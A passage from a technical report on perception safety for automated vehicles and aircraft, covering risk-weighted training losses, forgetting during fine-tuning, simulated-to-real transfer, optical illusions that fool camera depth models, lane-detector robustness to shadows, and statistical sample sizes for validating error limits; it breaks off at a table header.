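The function ρ estimates the future cost of making that error in that state, and λ sets how much it counts. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, developed this for a camera system that detects other aircraft so that its own aircraft can climb or descend out of the way. They calculated ρ by working through simulated encounters, with a rough model of how often the detector would miss the other aircraft later on. For a detector with confidence p, the risk is

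ρ = p × (future cost if detected) + (1 − p) × (future cost if missed)

They also used ρ to choose training images, weighting each state by the risk with the worst possible error minus the risk with no error. An aircraft so close that a collision is inevitable gets a low weight, because detecting it changes nothing. The highest weights go to aircraft that leave just enough time to avoid a collision.

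Corso and colleagues trained detectors on 10,000 simulated images and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would end in a near mid-air collision without evasive action. Choosing the training images by risk cut near collisions by 33 percent compared with a detector trained on evenly spread images. The new loss function alone helped only slightly, and combining it with the risk-based images cut near collisions by 37 percent.

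The loss improved results far more in the smaller experiment, which uses a camera to help balance an upright pendulum. It raised the average time to failure from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500. Estimates of the pendulum's angle can be wrong in either direction, and one direction is much more dangerous, so training can push the remaining errors towards the safer side. Missing an aircraft has no safer direction of error, which may explain the smaller gain in aircraft detection.

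The 37 percent result comes from simulated images and straight flight paths, and the risk calculation ignored false alarms. The method also assumes a perception system without memory, which rules out trackers. Corso and colleagues state that the method gives no safety guarantee. A later paper, *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023), worked in the opposite direction with the same detectors, simulating encounters to find what detection performance would keep the collision risk acceptable.

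Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) applied risk weighting to road vehicles in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*. They rated each pedestrian's criticality κ from 0 to 1, based on distance and how soon a collision could occur, and changed the exponent of the focal loss from γ to γ − κ. Recall for the most critical pedestrians rose from 88.1 to 90.6 percent in one detector and from 91.8 to 95.0 percent in another, with almost no change in overall average precision. The test set had only 159 such pedestrians, so the first detector found about four more of them and the second about five more.

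The formula may also emphasize the wrong cases. Dividing the new loss by the old one gives (1 − p)^(−κ). For a pedestrian of the highest criticality, the new loss is ten times as large as the old one if the detector already gives a score of 0.9, but only 1.1 times as large if the score is 0.1. The new loss therefore adds very little pressure to find people the detector misses outright. Lyssenko and colleagues leave weighting false alarms by risk to future work.

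Later papers use similar weighting to predict other road users' paths. *STRAP* (2025) multiplies the loss by a factor that grows with the estimated risk to the vehicle. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the penalty for any position error above a threshold. This is simpler, but it treats a large error as serious even when it could do no harm.

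### When a repair damages something else

A network uses the same weights in every condition, so fine-tuning a detector only on glare images can improve it in glare but make it worse at night. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities "catastrophic forgetting", and *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* warns that repeated repairs can cause recurring failures in settings the model once handled.

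The usual protection is to mix original training data into every batch. Luo and colleagues did this, and also rejected any version whose error on the original driving data rose by more than 10 percent. They then taught their models to stop at stop signs. One model stopped before the line in 89.7 percent of cases when it learned this skill alone, but in only 59.9 percent when it had learned the pedestrian task first, though it largely kept the pedestrian skill.

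Another protection is to fine-tune only a few numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large table of weights W and adds the product of two small tables:

new weights = W + B × A

A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix W contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,000, training adjusts only their 16,000 numbers. This limits how much the network's behaviour can change, and removing B × A restores the original network exactly.

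The evidence for LoRA is mixed and comes mostly from language models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a text model on a series of tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But the model also learned less with LoRA, and its final average accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 64.5 percent with full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six parameter-efficient methods, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

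Other studies found that LoRA gave little or no protection against forgetting. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a medical image-and-text model fine-tuned with LoRA on a second dataset lost more than half its performance on the first. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), LoRA lowered scores on two programming tests more than full fine-tuning did. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning could beat LoRA at both learning and remembering if the learning rate, the size of each training step, was low enough. For a road detector, LoRA is worth trying alongside a lower learning rate and original training data, but the team has to measure forgetting whichever methods it uses.

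A regression test does this by running the old and new detectors on the same images, which neither has trained on, and counting the changes in both directions. *RefineFly* (2026), a study of drone navigation, compares two trained models in this way:

repair rate = (failures that became successes) / (all earlier failures)

damage rate = (successes that became failures) / (all earlier successes)

The counts should be separate for each condition, as in this invented example with 1,000 pedestrian encounters.

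| Condition | Encounters | Missed before | Repaired | Newly missed | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 700 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Glare | 100 | 40 | 31 | 1 | 10 |
| Night | 200 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 45 |

The overall miss rate falls from 6.4 to 4.5 percent, but the miss rate at night doubles. The team can judge whether these differences are due to chance only from the encounters whose result changed. At night, 12 of the 14 changes were new misses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tests if repairs and new misses were equally likely. In daylight, the changes split five to four, which is no evidence of a real change. The team has to compare false alarms in the same way.

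### From simulated images to real ones

Simulated and generated images differ from real ones in ways that people may not notice but a network can learn. For instance, artificial fog may be too even, or it may be too thick or too thin where the distances used to generate it were estimated wrongly. A detector trained on these images gets better at detecting objects in that artificial fog, but the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

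Mohamed and Huang found that training a detector on artificial fog improved its performance on artificial fog but not on real fog. Average precision on artificial fog rose from 26.4 to 31.9. On 1,140 real foggy images from another dataset, the detector trained only on clear-weather images scored 6.5, the one trained on artificial fog scored 6.3, and one trained on several densities of artificial fog scored 5.9.

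They then fine-tuned the detectors on about 800 real foggy images set aside for training. A detector not previously trained on artificial fog scored 25.5. Those first trained on artificial fog scored between 23.6 and 24.9, and a tenfold higher learning rate raised their scores to between 25.7 and 26.7. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images and the 25.5 comes from the default rate.

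The basic check is to train the same network with and without the synthetic images, tune both versions equally, and test them on real images of the condition. The test should also include clear images from the same cameras. The real foggy images in this study came from a different region and different cameras, so fog may not have caused much of the fall to 6.5.

Artificial images that look realistic still need this test. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of artificial fog images, and in 93 percent of judgements people found the new method's image more realistic than an older method's. But detectors trained on the older method's images did about as well on real fog as those trained on the new ones.

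*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) took detectors trained on synthetic bad weather and tested them, unchanged, on real rain, sleet, fog and snow. The paper's method beat its closest rival by 2.7 to 3.6 points of average precision, so its advantage carried over to real weather. But both methods used synthetic weather for training, so the comparison does not show how much the synthetic images contributed.

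Better detection on real images may not improve driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) improved three detectors and tested each with two planners in simulated drives. One planner completed more drives with all three improved detectors, but the other did so with only two of them. Even with perfect information about the objects in view, the second planner succeeded in just 56.8 percent of drives, which limited how much better perception could help it.

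Luo and colleagues then tested a full-size car without further training on real images. It passed the emerging pedestrian safely in four of five runs, up from one of five before the training. With so few runs, luck alone would produce an improvement that large about one time in ten.

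## Optical illusions: how they fool models and how far training helps

In a March 2025 video, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road, sky and scenery behind it. The car was running Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. It went through the wall without braking, at 40 mph according to ZME Science. A Lexus with a Luminar lidar stopped in front of the same wall. According to George (2025), in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)*, both cars had stopped for a dummy child earlier in the video, so the Tesla could brake for an obstacle that its cameras detected.

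The video is poor evidence of how often a Tesla would make this mistake. Hawkins points out in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* that Autopilot comes on at 39 mph in the published version and at 42 mph in the raw footage, so there was probably more than one take. Viewers don't know how many runs there were or whether the car stopped in any of them. The hole in the wall had such a neat cartoon outline that somebody probably cut it beforehand. Luminar lent the Lexus and promoted the video, although Rober says the company did not pay him.

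Critics also noticed that Autopilot switched off just before the impact. Rober said this happened 17 frames before the car hit the wall, in a post quoted in Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*. If the footage ran at 30 frames a second, that is 0.57 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph covers about 10 metres. Stopping from that speed takes about 23 metres at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, so the car was already too close to the wall to stop when Autopilot switched off.

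Later that month another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test on a closed course with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes the runs, and CBT News gives the software versions.

| Test | Car | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Tesla Model Y | Cameras, Autopilot | Drove through the wall |
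| Rober | Lexus | Lidar | Stopped |
| Paul | Tesla Model Y | Cameras, older computer (HW3), Full Self-Driving 12.5.4.2 | Driver had to brake in every run |
| Paul | Tesla Cybertruck | Newer cameras and computer (HW4), Full Self-Driving 13.2.8 | Stopped in every run |

The Cybertruck's result shows that a car with only cameras can detect at least one such wall, but not what made the difference, because the cameras, computer, software and vehicle all changed at once. Paul's wall was also a printed picture, which may be easier to tell from a real road with a sharper camera. When he crept towards it in the Model Y, the car detected the wall only when almost touching it. Futurism quotes him as saying that the car's shadow had begun to appear on the wall by then, and Carscoops mentions the parking sensors as another possible explanation.

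### What a single image cannot show

A camera records the direction that light comes from, but not how far the light has travelled. In the usual model of a camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a horizontal distance from the centre of the image of

x = f × X / Z

Here f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a bush 2 metres to the side and 100 metres ahead appears 20 pixels from the centre. A dab of paint 0.6 metres to the side, on a wall 30 metres ahead, appears in the same place. A painter who scaled every point of the scene in this way, and matched its colour and brightness, would make the wall look identical to the open road from that position.

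If a wall is painted to look exactly like a road, a network that processes one image at a time will give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Training can only change which one. Ordinary driving data will teach the network to report a road, because real roads are far more common than such walls. A training set with enough painted walls could teach it to report a wall, but then the car would brake on real roads. More data or a larger network cannot fix this, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

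Training can make use of the flaws in real paintings. A painted wall has edges and perhaps seams, its shadows may fall the wrong way, and its horizon may not line up with the real one. At 30 metres, a wall 6 metres wide covers only 200 pixels of the image, so the image also includes a good deal of the real scenery around it. A model can learn to treat a road with a straight vertical edge as suspicious. But this relies on how paintings usually look, so a better painting, or a view that leaves out the edges, could still fool the model.

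### What a second viewpoint adds

Even a perfect painting matches the real scene from only one position. A stereo camera uses this by taking two images from slightly different places. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. This shift is called the disparity:

disparity = focal length × baseline / distance

The baseline is the distance between the two lenses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 metres, a wall 30 metres away has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.3 / 30 = 10 pixels, while a stretch of road 100 metres away has a disparity of 3 pixels. A picture of that distant road painted on the wall has a disparity of 10 pixels, however realistic it is.

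Distance measurements from a stereo camera become less precise further away. If the software matches the camera's two images with an error of one pixel, it will place a wall that is 30 metres away somewhere between 27 and 33 metres. The same error at 100 metres gives a distance between 75 and 150 metres.

A single camera also gets a second viewpoint by moving, but a less useful one. Suppose a tree stands 10 metres to the side and 100 metres ahead, and appears 100 pixels from the centre of the image. After the car drives 3 metres, the real tree appears at 103 pixels, while a tree painted to look the same on a wall 30 metres ahead appears at 111. But a point directly in the line of travel stays still in the image, whether it is real or painted. A model that compares successive images could therefore detect a painted wall from how its outer parts move. The Cybertruck may have done this, but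 neither its success nor the reports of the test show that it did.

Stereo vision has its own illusions. Objects reflected in a mirror appear in both images as if they were behind it, so the disparity gives the distance to the reflection rather than to the mirror. If a window is clean, the software may match the scenery behind the glass and fail to detect the window.

### Pictures, screens and glass

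*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well single-image and stereo models perform on such scenes. Its dataset covers nearly 3,000 scenes and five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors.

Most of the 178,912 training frames came from web videos, which have neither a second view nor measured distances. The researchers estimated the distances with an existing depth model. The illusion fooled this model too, so they replaced its estimates for the illusion with a flat plane fitted to the real surface around it. They created the second view by shifting each pixel according to its disparity. For mirrors, which were hard to find on the web, they used AI-generated videos.

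The test set has 617 frames from 72 real scenes, recorded with a stereo camera and a lidar depth camera that measured the true distances. These scenes contain only paintings, pictures and screens. For mirrors and glass, Yao and colleagues used Booster, an existing dataset of shiny and transparent objects. The table gives the percentage of pixels with a disparity error of more than two pixels. In the stereo example above, a two-pixel error would place the wall at 25 or 37.5 metres instead of 30.

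| Model | Input | Paintings, pictures and screens | Booster: transparent surfaces | Booster: other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61.5 | 78.0 | 47.3 |
| Depth Pro, scaled to the true distances | One image | 45.0 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| VGGT | Several images | 53.3 | 72.2 | 32.3 |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 24.3 | 67.8 | 13.1 |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 23.5 | 70.0 | 14.9 |
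| Yao and colleagues' model | Stereo pair | 26.7 | 56.8 | 10.1 |

Pictures and screens fooled the single-image models, as expected from the geometry. The stereo models made far fewer errors on them but lost most of this advantage on transparent surfaces. VGGT did badly on pictures and screens despite having more than one view. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues, so a second viewpoint helps only if the network uses it properly.

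Their remedy combines both kinds of depth estimate. A vision-language model looks for mirrors, windows and other transparent or reflective objects, and further networks turn its output into a map of how far to trust the stereo estimate at each pixel. The program then rescales the single-image estimate to agree with the stereo one where stereo is reliable:

aligned disparity = s × single-image disparity + t

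The program chooses s and t to give the best fit. A final network merges the two estimates, giving more weight to the single-image estimate where stereo is likely to fail.

On transparent surfaces, the stereo part alone was off by more than two pixels for 80.4 percent of pixels. Simply adding the single-image estimate reduced this to 69.9 percent, and the full method reduced it to 56.8 percent, still more than half. The full method also did better than the other models on Booster's ordinary surfaces, so the improvement on glass did not reduce accuracy there. But on paintings, pictures and screens, it did slightly worse than plain stereo. The method is therefore useful mainly for glass and mirrors.

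However, the combined model's average error on transparent surfaces was larger than Depth Pro's (7.3 pixels versus 6.0), though Depth Pro had the advantage of being scaled to the true distances. The combined model also needs a lot of computing. Training took almost 20 days on four H100 processors, and the vision-language model adds to the computing needed for every image.

### Street art that looks three-dimensional

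Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, tried to correct single-image models without adding a second camera. They collected 468 photographs of chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements that make a flat or gently curved surface look three-dimensional. About 80 percent of the scenes are outdoors. They outlined each illusion by hand, excluding any real people or objects in front of it.

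They also cropped each photograph in four ways, always centred on the illusion. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from the full photograph, but predicted large obstacles from only the part with the drawing. The whole Depth Anything family generally produced stronger false shapes from the crops. This fits the argument that a single-image model relies on the surroundings to recognise an illusion.

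#### Two scores that need no true distances

Both of the study's scores start from the second difference, which measures how sharply a predicted surface bends at pixel i:

second difference = D(i − 1) − 2 × D(i) + D(i + 1)

The second difference of D, the model's predicted depth, is zero for three neighbouring values on a slope, such as 10, 11 and 12, and −4 for a bump such as 10, 12 and 10. Nguyen and colleagues rescale the predictions within each illusion, then take the absolute value of the second difference at every pixel. They use t for the sum of the largest tenth of these values and μ for the average of the largest nine tenths.

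The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) measures how much false structure the model reports. It treats the values of t for the full image and the crop as the two sides of a right-angled triangle and calculates the length of the third side:

DCS = √(mean t_full² + mean t_crop²) + mean of √(t_full² + t_crop²)

In the first term, the program averages each t over all the images before squaring it. If every pair had values of 300 and 400, both terms would be 500 and the DCS would be 1,000.

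The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the structure changes when the surroundings disappear:

CCS = (|mean of (μ_full − μ_crop)| + mean of |μ_full − μ_crop|) / √2

Lower is better for both. To check that the DCS responds to the illusion itself, the researchers digitally removed the illusions from four scenes. This lowered the score from 861 to 54. Adding noise to the edited images raised it only to 65.

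Seventeen existing models had a DCS between 460 and 2,083 on the benchmark. Each version of Depth Anything V2 scored about twice as high as the corresponding version of its predecessor, apparently because V2 draws all shapes more sharply, including false ones.

#### Fine-tuning with a frozen teacher

The remedy starts with two copies of the large version of Depth Anything V2. One copy, the teacher, stays unchanged. The other, the student, gets about 4 million adjustable numbers through low-rank adaptation, the method of fine-tuning described in the previous section. The training loss has two parts:

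1. Inside the illusion, it penalises second differences and pulls the student's surface towards simple planes. The program fits these planes to the teacher's depth in a narrow ring around the illusion, where the teacher is more likely to be right.
2. Outside the illusion, it penalises any departure from the teacher, so that the student keeps its ordinary abilities.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the student for one pass over the images from 421 of the scenes and kept 47 for testing. They also mixed in ordinary street photographs, on which the student was trained only to match the teacher.

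The DCS fell from 994.6 to 58.6 and the CCS by 87 percent. A large fall was likely, since the training directly penalises the structure that the DCS measures. A better test is whether the student's distance estimates improved on Yao and colleagues' real scenes, which it had not trained on. The table compares the full method with simpler kinds of fine-tuning. The last column gives the percentage of point pairs in ordinary photographs for which the model correctly identified the nearer point, where guessing would score 50.

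| Training | DCS | Pixels more than 2 pixels wrong on real illusions (%) | Nearer point identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 994.6 | 61.5 | – |
| Full method | 58.6 | 26.7 | 96.1 |
| Fit to a plane only | 59.7 | 32.8 | 93.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the decoder | 70.3 | 50.9 | 87.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder | 27.9 | 69.9 | 58.5 |

The full method more than halved the share of wrong pixels and came close to the stereo models' results, using one image instead of two. It made ordinary depth estimation only slightly worse. A student trained only to agree with the teacher identified the nearer point in 97.1 percent of pairs, about one percentage point more than the full method. Errors on standard indoor and road datasets hardly changed.

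Fine-tuning the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, produced the best DCS but the least accurate distances. The model was then little better than chance at telling which point was nearer, and it did worse on real illusions than it had without the training. A smooth surface can get a good DCS even if it is in the wrong place. A model that reported a painted wall as a smooth road could therefore score well, even though a car relying on it could hit the wall. Anyone who uses the DCS also needs a test with true distances.

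The same recipe did less for other models. ZoeDepth's DCS fell from 589 to 335, and its distance estimates on real illusions improved. The DCS of Marigold, which is based on an image generator, fell by 44 percent, but the share of pixels with errors above two pixels rose slightly, from 69.0 to 70.6 percent.

The comparison on real illusions first scales and shifts the single-image predictions to fit the true distances, which a car on the road wouldn't know. A stereo camera gets its scale from the known distance between its lenses. The training teaches the model to flatten things that look three-dimensional, so the model could also flatten a real pothole or kerb. The preservation loss and the outlines around real objects are meant to prevent this, but Nguyen and colleagues leave tests on potholes, kerbs and speed bumps to future work.

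### Shadows and tyre marks on the road

Drivers meet misleading shadows far more often than painted walls. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how shadows, tyre marks and other common sights affect lane-detection software. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, contains 14 kinds of disturbance at five levels of severity, all built in the driving simulator CARLA.

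The benchmark uses the word "illusion" broadly. It includes tyre marks and fence shadows that can look like lane lines, but also parked cars that cover real lines and some reflections that wash out the paint.

Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 simulated images without disturbances and tested them on 50,292 others, which included each scene with and without the disturbance. Accuracy is the percentage of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the true position. The F1 score combines precision and recall for whole lane lines, and a line counts as found only if more than 85 percent of its points are correct. The table gives the average fall across the seven detectors, in percentage points.

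| Disturbance | Kinds | Fall in accuracy | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface and edge | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic in the way | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | From streetlights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | Of sunlight, of streetlights, from vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Average over the benchmark | | 5.27 | 10.49 |

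Shadows reduced accuracy the most, but reflections reduced the F1 score slightly more than shadows did, and F1 matters more if the car needs whole lines. The severe cases were also much worse than the averages. At the mildest level accuracy fell by 2.5 points and F1 by 6.9, while at the most severe level they fell by 19.1 and 33.9. If the five levels counted equally and the damage grew with severity, the average fall in accuracy would be at least 5.8 points. The reported average of 5.27 suggests that mild images carry more weight. An error limit for deceptive shadows should therefore specify the severity it applies to.

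The remedy is a form of hard-example training. The program selects images on which the detector's accuracy is below average. In these images, it finds areas that strongly influenced the detector but contain no lane line, and areas that the detector wrongly ignored. It cuts out both kinds of area and blends them into other training images, so that the detector learns to find the lines despite them.

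Zhang and colleagues tried this on two of the detectors, LaneATT and UFLD. It raised accuracy under the disturbances by an average of 4.23 points, compared with 1.24 for standard methods such as covering or mixing parts of images. The two detectors had lost 4.9 points on average, so the method recovered most of the loss. The size of the gain is hard to confirm because, in a later check of the method's settings, LaneATT's accuracy is about 89.7 percent, well above the 78.9 percent it reached on undisturbed scenes in the main results.

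The study also tested four vision-language models on questions about driving scenes. Another language model graded their answers, and the disturbances lowered the grades by only 2.0 points on average. Traffic lowered the grades most and shadows least, the reverse of their effect on the lane detectors' accuracy. Adjusting the wording of the instructions as well as the images raised the grades by 3.8 points. However, grades for written answers are weak evidence of whether a car would stay in its lane.

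#### What the simulated scenes can show

As with artificial snow or fog, the simulated scenes with and without the fence's shadow are otherwise identical, so the shadow must have caused any difference in the result. But the team cannot use the simulator to find out how common such shadows are, or whether real ones would have the same effect.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of simulated and real images, the lane detector LaneATT reached an F1 score of 96.8 on the real-road dataset TuSimple after training on real images and 91.6 after training on simulated ones. Adding 100 real images to the simulated training set raised the latter score to 94.2. These results show that ordinary lane lines in the simulator look enough like real ones for training to carry over, but not that a simulated shadow fools a detector as often as a real one.

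In another experiment, they took detectors trained on real roads and fine-tuned them on the simulated images.

| Real dataset | F1 on real roads, before and after | F1 on LanEvil++, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.8 → 95.4 | 48.3 → 62.9 |
| CULane | 76.7 → 76.1 | 56.0 → 68.4 |
| LLAMAS | 93.7 → 93.1 | 58.3 → 67.0 |

Scores on real roads fell by between 0.5 and 1.4 points. The simulated training images contained no illusions, so the gains on LanEvil++ are not evidence that the detectors learned to resist them. The detectors may simply have adapted to the look of the simulator.

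The disturbances affected driving more than the fall in accuracy might suggest. LMDrive, a driving system based on a vision-language model, drifted more than 28.5 centimetres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 77.5 percent of simulated tests with disturbances and 11.25 percent of those without. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, drifted that far in 92 percent of frames in scenes with damaged roads, the category that had reduced the lane detectors' accuracy least. The share of correct lane points is a poor measure of danger because a few wrong points near the car can steer it off course.

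The researchers also rebuilt four of the routes on a tabletop, with lamps to cast the shadows and textured patches for road damage, and drove two small robots along them. One robot, which used LaneATT, completed 32 of 40 runs without disturbances and 9 of 40 with them. The other, which used vision-language models, completed 23 and 4. Real shadows and patches can therefore cause failures too, although a toy-sized robot that updates its steering every half second is very different from a car.

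### Illusions missing from the training data

A carmaker cannot photograph every illusion in advance, so the value of these remedies depends on how well they work on kinds of illusion that were absent from training. None of the three studies tested this directly by leaving one kind out of training at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing whether training on one kind of illusion helps with others. They trained on street art and tested on Yao and colleagues' scenes, which include videos on screens. Their own collection has some billboards but is mostly paintings and drawings, so the screens were probably the least familiar part of the test. The published results combine screens with paintings and pictures, so the gain on screens alone is unknown. The student model failed to predict a flat surface for a drawing of a cube that appeared to stick out, which suggests that the training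 does not transfer well. Nguyen and colleagues think this is probably because the training images lacked this type of illusion. Their benchmark did not cover shadows, glass or reflections.

Yao and colleagues trained on all three kinds of illusion in their real test set. Booster was a new dataset, but the training data already included mirrors and the method is specifically designed to detect glass. For the lane detectors, the gain of 4.23 points is good evidence of general improvement if the hard examples came only from the undisturbed training images, since every disturbance in the test would then be new, but not if they included disturbed scenes.

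The stereo models provide better evidence of success on unfamiliar illusions. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of the comparison, RAFT-Stereo and Selective-RAFT, neither fine-tuned on illusions, did better on paintings, pictures and screens than the model Yao and colleagues had trained for the purpose. They did not need training on similar paintings, because disparity depends on where the surface is, not on what is painted on it.

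A team that relies on training can measure how well it transfers by leaving out each kind of illusion in turn. It trains one detector on all the kinds and another on all but fence shadows, for example, and tests both on fence shadows:

share of the gain that transfers = (errors before training − errors with the kind left out) / (errors before training − errors with the kind included)

Suppose the detector mistakes 40 percent of fence shadows for lane lines before training, 10 percent after training on every listed kind of shadow, and 34 percent after training on every listed kind except fence shadows. Only (40 − 34) / (40 − 10), or 20 percent, of the gain transfers from the other kinds. The team could use the 10 percent figure for fence shadows but should expect an error rate closer to 34 percent for an unlisted kind of shadow.

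## Testing whether the limit is met in each condition

A detector that mistakes 10 percent of the fence shadows in a test for lane lines may have a true error rate of 15 percent, especially if the test had few shadows or most of them came from one fence. Validation has to show that the true rate is within the error limit, with a stated chance of being wrong. A team can do this in five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, it writes down the limit for each condition, as derived from the safety target, along with the rule for deciding which recordings belong to the condition, what counts as an error, and the chance of a wrong verdict it will accept.
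2. It divides the recordings into separate parts, keeping each drive whole.
3. It uses one part to choose the confidence threshold and any other settings.
4. It runs the finished component on another part.
5. It reports each condition separately, with the number of independent units behind the result.

An independent unit is a piece of test data that counts as a separate draw, usually a whole drive.

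If a team defines "low sun" after seeing the errors, it can draw the boundary so that the worst images fall outside it. If it chooses a threshold because that threshold worked well on certain images, part of the success is luck, so the error rate measured on those images is too low.

### How many drives a test needs

Suppose the true error rate is just above the limit α. Each independent unit is then free of errors with a probability of about 1 − α, and all n units are free of errors with a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. A team that accepts a chance δ of wrongly passing the component needs this probability to be no more than δ. Taking logarithms gives the minimum number of units:

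n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 1 percent and a δ of 0.025, n is at least 3.689 / 0.01005, which rounds up to 368 units. The table also shows how many units the team needs if one of them contains an error.

| Error limit | Units needed with no errors | Units needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 54 |
| 1% | 368 | 555 |
| 0.1% | 3,688 | 5,570 |

A limit ten times as strict requires about ten times as many units, but reducing the chance of a wrong verdict, δ, by the same factor adds far fewer. With a 1 percent limit, cutting δ from 0.025 to 0.0025 raises the number of units from 368 to 597.

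The formula also gives the strictest limit that n units can support, 1 − δ^(1/n). Ten rainy drives without an error can show only that the error rate in rain is below about 31 percent.

These numbers are minimums, and a component that meets the limit can easily fail a test of the minimum size. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, it has only a 16 percent chance of completing 368 drives without an error. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about 0.03 percent. A team should therefore record well over 368 drives and use a test that allows a few errors.

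The strictest limits are impractical to test directly. The BMW framework allowed the car to fail in 5 of every 10 million encounters with a partly blocked lane. Showing that the car meets this limit would take about 7.4 million encounters without a failure, or about 370 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. Each of the three separate sensor channels may fail in 4 of every 10,000 encounters. Showing that a channel meets this limit takes only about 9,200 encounters, many of which a team can stage on a track, but the team also needs evidence that the channels fail independently.

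### Why one aircraft example needs 26,393 samples

For the camera system that detects No Entry signs, Pai calculates a much larger number, although the limit is a lenient 12.4 percent. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2 × ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates. Pai sets it to 0.012, half the gap between the 10 percent allowed in testing and the 12.4 percent allowed in use. With a δ of 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 independent samples.

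The number depends heavily on what the test has to show. All the rows below use Pai's δ of 0.001.

| What the test has to show | Independent samples |
|---|---|
| The measured rate is within 1.2 points of the true rate, whatever the true rate is (Hoeffding) | 26,393 |
| The same, for a true rate near 10% (normal approximation) | about 6,800 |
| The true rate is below 12.4%, after a measured rate of 10% (normal approximation) | about 1,800 |
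| The true rate is below 12.4%, after no misses at all | 53 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so its bound has to allow for a rate of 50 percent, where random variation is greatest. Pai calls this bound a pessimistic worst case and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. The 53 samples in the last row are of little use to him, because a detector that misses one image in ten would almost certainly miss at least one of them.

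None of these numbers applies to the original target of 2 missed signs in 10,000. Testing that target directly would take 18,443 failure-free approaches to a sign, or about 9,200 flights with two signs each. The twelve images from each approach count together as one unit.

### Moving a threshold to a new condition

A component that passes in clear weather may still fail in rain. ISO 21448's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not cover others. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Milin Patel and Rolf Jung, Kempten University of Applied Sciences, October 2026) measures what happens when the environment changes.

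They tested lidar car detectors, each made up of four PointPillars networks trained from different random starting points. A detector reports a car only if at least three of the four networks propose overlapping boxes. It then calculates the detection's uncertainty from either how poorly the boxes overlap or how low the networks' confidence is, and rejects the detection if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

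The error limit applies to false detections. For each frame (one lidar scan), Patel and Jung calculated the share of accepted detections that were wrong, then averaged this share over all frames. They set limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent before seeing any results, and added limits of 5 and 10 percent for exploration.

The threshold was chosen with Learn then Test, a method that tests candidates from strictest to most lenient and stops when the data can no longer show that the limit holds. This keeps the chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit to at most 5 percent, but only for data like those used to choose it. The same threshold was then applied in another condition, and a 95 percent confidence interval was calculated for the error rate there.

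| Verdict | Confidence interval for the error rate |
|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely at or below the limit |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit |
| Not determined | Extends from below the limit to above it |

The chance of wrongly declaring the limit applicable is at most 2.5 percent if the units are independent.

Patel and Jung chose thresholds in one condition and applied them in another. They did this in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets, each of which had its own detector. They tested distance on both datasets but rain only on nuScenes. With two measures of uncertainty, five random splits of the data and the three most lenient limits, this gave 240 outcomes. At the two strictest limits, there was too little data to choose any threshold.

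| Outcome | Each frame counts as a unit | Each recording counts as a unit |
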